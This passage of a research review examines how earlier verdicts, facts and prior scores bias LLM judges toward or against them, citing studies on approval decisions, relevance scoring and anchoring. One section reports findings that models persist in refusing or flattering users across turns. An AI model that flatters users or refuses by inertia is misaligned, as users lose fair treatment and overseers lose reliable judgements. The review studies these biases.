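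If the results are interpreted using the formula, "yes" became more likely after every kind of history, and more so after a mostly-"no" history than after a mostly-"yes" one. That would be contrast, although the paper presents its main result as conformity to the earlier verdicts. The results split by item also fit this interpretation. Answers shifted 5.5 points toward the earlier verdicts when those were also correct for the new item and 11.6 points away when they were not, so they moved toward the correct answer in both cases. The models may therefore have learned something about the standard from the correctly judged examples, though the author counted "yes" as correct for every borderline item.

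The average score was −0.041 for items that got the same answer all ten times when the model judged them alone, and −0.135 for items with the most divided answers. This is the clearest result, and it doesn't depend on the direction. Demonstrations also had the most effect where the model was nearly undecided.

The average shift was about the same after 5 exchanges as after 50. A follow-up with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B placed five "no" verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a history of 50 exchanges, with the other 45 evenly split. Scores were between −0.36 and −0.39 in every case, but a fully balanced history of 50 had already given these two models an average score of about −0.38 on the same items. Because the five "no" verdicts had no visible effect in any position, the test can't show whether position matters, though the paper concludes that it is irrelevant.

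The result is also limited because the author built all 63 test items, and five outside raters agreed poorly on which code items were borderline. About 7% of the responses also contained no readable yes or no, and counting all of them against the effect would shrink d to −0.025.

### When the verdicts are the model's own

Drift is worrying because one mistaken verdict could lead to the next, but scripted histories leave out this possibility. *AMEL* tested it more directly by having three small models judge all 21 items of a domain in a single conversation. When the good items came first, the borderline ones next and the bad ones last, the probability of "no" rose from 0.07 to 1.0 by the fourteenth item.

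A judge with no memory would also produce this rise, which the paper describes as drift, because the items got worse. The sorted order caused no significant overall shift compared with judging each item alone (d = −0.07). When good and bad items alternated, verdicts did shift (d = −0.46), but the shift did not grow over the conversation. The test therefore shows that judging in a batch can change verdicts, but not that the effect of a model's own earlier verdicts builds up into a trend.

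### Lower scores after better documents

Contrast is much clearer in a study of search results. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models score how well documents answered a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight documents whose correct score was either 3 or 0, and ended with four or eight whose correct score was 2.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored the final documents lower when the earlier ones were highly relevant than when they were irrelevant. For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-4's average score was 0.88 after four highly relevant documents and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. The researchers call this threshold priming, because the earlier documents seem to set the threshold for a good score. They cite work by Scholer and colleagues (2013) that found the same effect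 in people.

The models wrote all their scores one after another in a single answer. When a model reached the final documents, it had usually just written several high or several low scores. Copying those would have moved the next score in the opposite direction from the one observed, so any copying must have been weaker than the contrast.

Llama 2 with 70 billion weights was an exception. It showed contrast when there were four documents before and four after, no clear effect with four before and eight after, and a slight shift toward the earlier scores with eight before and eight after (p = 0.049). Chen and colleagues suggest that this reversal may be anchoring, a pull toward an earlier value.

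All of the documents were in the prompt before the model wrote its first score, so it could compare them all before scoring any, which it can't do when items arrive one at a time. There was also no batch without earlier documents for comparison, so the results can't show whether good documents lowered later scores, bad documents raised them, or both.

### Changing the decision without changing the case

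In a normal series, the verdicts and the contents of the cases vary together. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. Their models decided requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims under written rules. Before each request, the prompt gave three past cases, each with a list of facts and, in most conditions, a recorded decision.

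The main test used 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the game store Steam. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one to three of four trials. For each request, they wrote three near-copies that the rules would approve and three that the rules would deny. They then showed either set with "APPROVE" on all three cases, with "DENY" on all three, or with no decisions. These are DeepSeek's approval rates:

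| Recorded decisions | Facts that support approval | Facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, the approval rate was 55.1%. Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 percentage points on average, which is assimilation. Changing the facts had the opposite effect. When the past cases had no recorded decisions, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial.

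GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same two effects, at +32.7 and −21.0 points. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 only for the effect of recorded decisions, using policies of invented organizations, and found an effect of +30.9 points.

The facts lowered approval by similar amounts whether the right answer was to approve or to deny, so their effect was not simply a useful correction. Facts can correct a judgement. For example, a request to refund a game after three hours of play should look worse next to three requests made within the two-hour limit, if that limit decides the matter. To test whether this explained the effect, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written rules. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points for requests they would approve and by 23.3 points for those they would deny.

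Yao and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may infer from approvable cases what the new request lacks, and count that against the request even when the rules don't make the omission decisive. Or approvable cases may raise the model's standard for approval, regardless of what the request lacks. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### Why assimilation and contrast occur together

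If the earlier verdicts and the facts of the earlier cases push the next verdict in opposite directions, a series of correct verdicts shows only their net effect. In the film-review prompt, six "positive" labels would make that label more likely for a lukewarm ninth review, but the enthusiasm of the six reviews would make the ninth look unenthusiastic by comparison.

The results for correctly decided cases show this partial cancellation. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after approvable cases marked APPROVE and 28.7% after deniable cases marked DENY. The effect of the recorded decisions therefore outweighed the opposing effect, but by only 15.4 points.

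Assimilation depended much more on similarity than contrast did. In a further experiment, the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points, while the effect of the facts only went from −29.0 to −22.3. The reported averages imply that if these less similar cases carried correct decisions, past approvable cases would lead to about 7 points fewer approvals than deniable ones, changing the overall result from assimilation to contrast.

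This second situation is the more typical one, because items in an ordinary series are seldom near-copies of each other. Yao and colleagues also tested it with the model's own verdicts. In each conversation, DeepSeek first decided three clear-cut cases, either all approvable or all deniable. It decided all 768 of these cases correctly across all conversations. Its approval rate for the next request was 9.4 percentage points lower after approvable cases than after deniable ones. The 95% interval ran from −26.8 to +5.4 points, so the result is compatible with contrast, no effect or slight assimilation.

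These experiments show that, for close decisions in DeepSeek and Luna, the decisions recorded for earlier items pull the next decision toward them, while the facts of those items push it away from the decision they support. Three explanations remain conjecture: that the pull comes from attention heads that copy labels, that the push comes from a moving standard, and that the same two influences explain Chen and colleagues' relevance scores or the shifts in *AMEL*. In both studies, the earlier verdicts almost always agreed with the facts of the earlier items, so the results can't separate the two influences.

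### A low score from an earlier round

A judge may also see an earlier score for the item it is judging, for example when a writing system revises a text until it passes. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included the attempt number and a prior score chosen at random between 0 and 3.99.

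This note lowered the average score in all eight models, and in seven of them the 95% interval excluded zero. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

Copying a digit can't explain the most detailed of these results. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave "5" a probability of 0.93 as the first digit of its score without the note. With the note, it gave "4" a probability of almost 1, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. Its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, perhaps because it treated the note as a sign that the text had a flaw.

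On another text, GPT-4.1's score did depend on the prior score, rising by about 0.27 for each additional point. A warning to disregard the note removed this dependence, but the total drop was still 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. The note therefore had an effect that didn't depend on the number in it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real labels from a system that checks advertising messages for prohibited content. In one group of 219 messages, GPT-4.1 classified 76.3% correctly when the prompt included no earlier label and 68.5% when it included a wrong one. The share of messages to which it gave that wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The warning did help here, because with the warning GPT-4.1 was equally accurate whether or not the prompt included the wrong label.

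The numerical tests used only failing scores, so they can't show whether a high prior score would raise the new one. Each prior score was also for the same text the model was judging, so the tests don't measure drift from one item to the next. A failing score for the same text is relevant evidence if it is genuine, and nothing in the prompts indicated that the researchers had picked it at random.

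### What each account predicts

The mechanisms found in few-shot prompts make different predictions about a series of judgements. The table applies each in its simplest form. "Pull" means a shift toward the verdict that was most common earlier in the conversation:

| Change to the conversation | Literal copying | Entrainment | Lookup by class | Task inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier items less similar to the new one | Same pull | Same pull | Weaker pull | Weaker pull |
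| Earlier verdicts in other words ("accept" for "yes") | No pull | No pull | Little pull | Pull remains |
| Verdicts from another speaker | Same pull | Same pull | Same pull | Depends on how reliable the speaker seems |
| Same items and verdicts in another order | Little change, unless the verdicts form a pattern | No change | Late verdicts count more | No change, unless the standard seems to shift |
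| A long unrelated passage before the new item | Little change | Little change | Weaker pull if the passage draws attention away | No change |
| Equal numbers of both verdicts | No pull | No pull | No general pull | Answers move toward an even split |

As with the film reviews, entrainment by mere presence would produce no pull once both verdict words had appeared.

Researchers have tested some of these changes, and the most informative test used past cases from another request. "APPROVE" appeared three times in both sets of cases, so literal copying and entrainment should have worked equally well with either. Yet most of the effect disappeared when the cases didn't resemble the new request. This fits a lookup that gives more weight to similar examples, but it also fits a model that reasonably treats the decision on a near-copy as better evidence of how to apply the rules. The two sets also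 differed in which rules they relied on, so similarity may not be the whole cause.

*AMEL* also replaced the earlier judgements with factual questions, such as the capital of France. After 50 of these, the average score on the code items was −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, which did not differ significantly from zero, and −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. After 50 evenly split judgements, the scores were −0.30 and −0.45. Most of the shift therefore depended on the earlier judgements, not just the length of the conversation. But this test removed both the verdicts and the relevant items, so it can't show which mattered.

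The evenly split histories count against simple copying as the main cause. Two equally frequent labels should have cancelled out, but the shift was nearly as large as after mostly-"no" histories. Task inference could explain this if the formula's reading is right, since a model that says "yes" to only 13% of code submissions might become more lenient after seeing that half of the earlier ones passed. But it doesn't explain the mostly-"no" histories, where only a tenth had passed and "yes" still became more likely. Most of the earlier code in those histories was bad, so contrast could have made the new submission look better.

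Two studies seem to disagree on whether it matters who gave the earlier verdicts. Yao and colleagues presented the past cases in a user's message, in the model's own turn or as the result of a database search. The recorded decisions raised approval by 43.4, 46.3 and 40.8 points respectively, with no detectable difference between the three. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), by contrast, found that attribution matters when a model gets a second chance to answer the same question. Seeing its first answer made a model more likely to keep it. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. The model then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the first answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

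The results are compatible because all three formats in the first study presented the cases as database records, even in the model's own turn, so none suggested that the model itself had made the decisions. A head that copies tokens by matching their surroundings wouldn't distinguish "my answer" from "another model's answer" unless earlier layers had written that difference into the states it compares. The second study therefore suggests that something beyond literal copying is involved, at least when the question stays the same.

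The other changes remain largely untested. *AMEL* came close to renaming the labels by asking "Should this code be rejected?", so that "yes" meant rejection. But it used this question throughout the conversation, so the earlier and later verdicts still used the same words. This was meant to test whether negative histories have more influence because of the word "no" or the idea of rejection, but with 21 items per model the differences were not significant. A better test of renaming would use "accept" and "reject" for the earlier items and "yes" and "no" for the new one. Placing the "no" verdicts at the start of a long history separated them from the new item, but the balanced judgements in between had a strong effect of their own.

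None of the four accounts readily explains the effect of the past cases' facts. When those cases are shown without decisions, the model has no label to copy or look up. Task inference could explain the effect only if the model also infers from the cases how good a typical request is, and then compares the new one with it.

### Looking inside the model

None of these studies ablated or patched parts of a model while it judged a series of items, so they don't connect the shift to any attention head. The closest work looks at internal states or attention in other kinds of conversation.

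In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked whether refusing, flattering the user or getting a fact wrong makes a model more likely to do the same in its next answer. For each behaviour, they added the probability that it recurs after an answer with it to the probability that it stays absent after an answer without it. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 over three open models and six datasets, and was highest for refusal (nearly 1.6) and lowest for factual errors (about 1.1).

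The researchers also compared the models' internal states at the start of answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. The behaviour persisted more when the angle between the two average states was larger (rank correlation 0.78). They describe this as a geometric trap that keeps the model in one region of its internal space.

The correlation doesn't show that the geometry causes the persistence. The earlier answers may not cause it either, because the researchers had arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. A model without memory would also tend to refuse two similar harmful requests in a row. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect, which is consistent with both explanations. Comparing these answers with answers to the same questions asked separately would distinguish the two explanations.

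Attention patterns give a more specific hint. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that act step by step in games, web shops and similar environments. As the conversation grew, the models attended more to their own earlier replies, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Each token in a new reply attended especially to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. If every reply began with a verdict, this pattern would make the new verdict attend to the old ones, much as an induction head would.

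Regularly clearing most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score across eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9, so the long history hurt performance. But Wan and colleagues averaged attention over all heads in the final layer, which hides what any single head does. Clearing the history also removed other content, including old observations that might have distracted the model.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) added and removed parts of the prompts given to six open models with up to seven billion weights, to measure how much an irrelevant number contributed to the probability of each answer. High numbers usually raised the models' estimates, but the number's measured contribution did not always change in the same direction. The paper does not examine the models' components or make any claim about the mechanism inside them.

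These conversations differ greatly from the prompts in which researchers have identified heads. Gao and Gao traced label lookup in small base models with at most twelve short demonstrations, and their formula for attention failed at eighteen. In practice, a judge is a much larger, instruction-tuned model that reads whole documents, and its verdicts are hundreds or thousands of tokens apart. In Liu's tests, instruction tuning and the chat format reduced or reversed the pull of one-sided labels.

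Many current models also write out their reasoning before they decide. The verdict then depends partly on that reasoning, and earlier verdicts can influence it by changing what the model writes. On requests under the invented policies, recorded decisions shifted DeepSeek's approval rate by 55.1 percentage points without reasoning and still shifted it by 37.5 points with reasoning. When the prompt contained no past cases, reasoning lowered the approval rate from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may account for part of the difference between the two shifts.

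Researchers could start to close this gap with an open instruction-tuned model. They could run it twice on Yao and colleagues' cases, changing only the recorded decisions, and patch the outputs of individual attention heads from one run into the other. Repeating this without recorded decisions, and changing the facts instead, would show whether contrast depends on the same heads.
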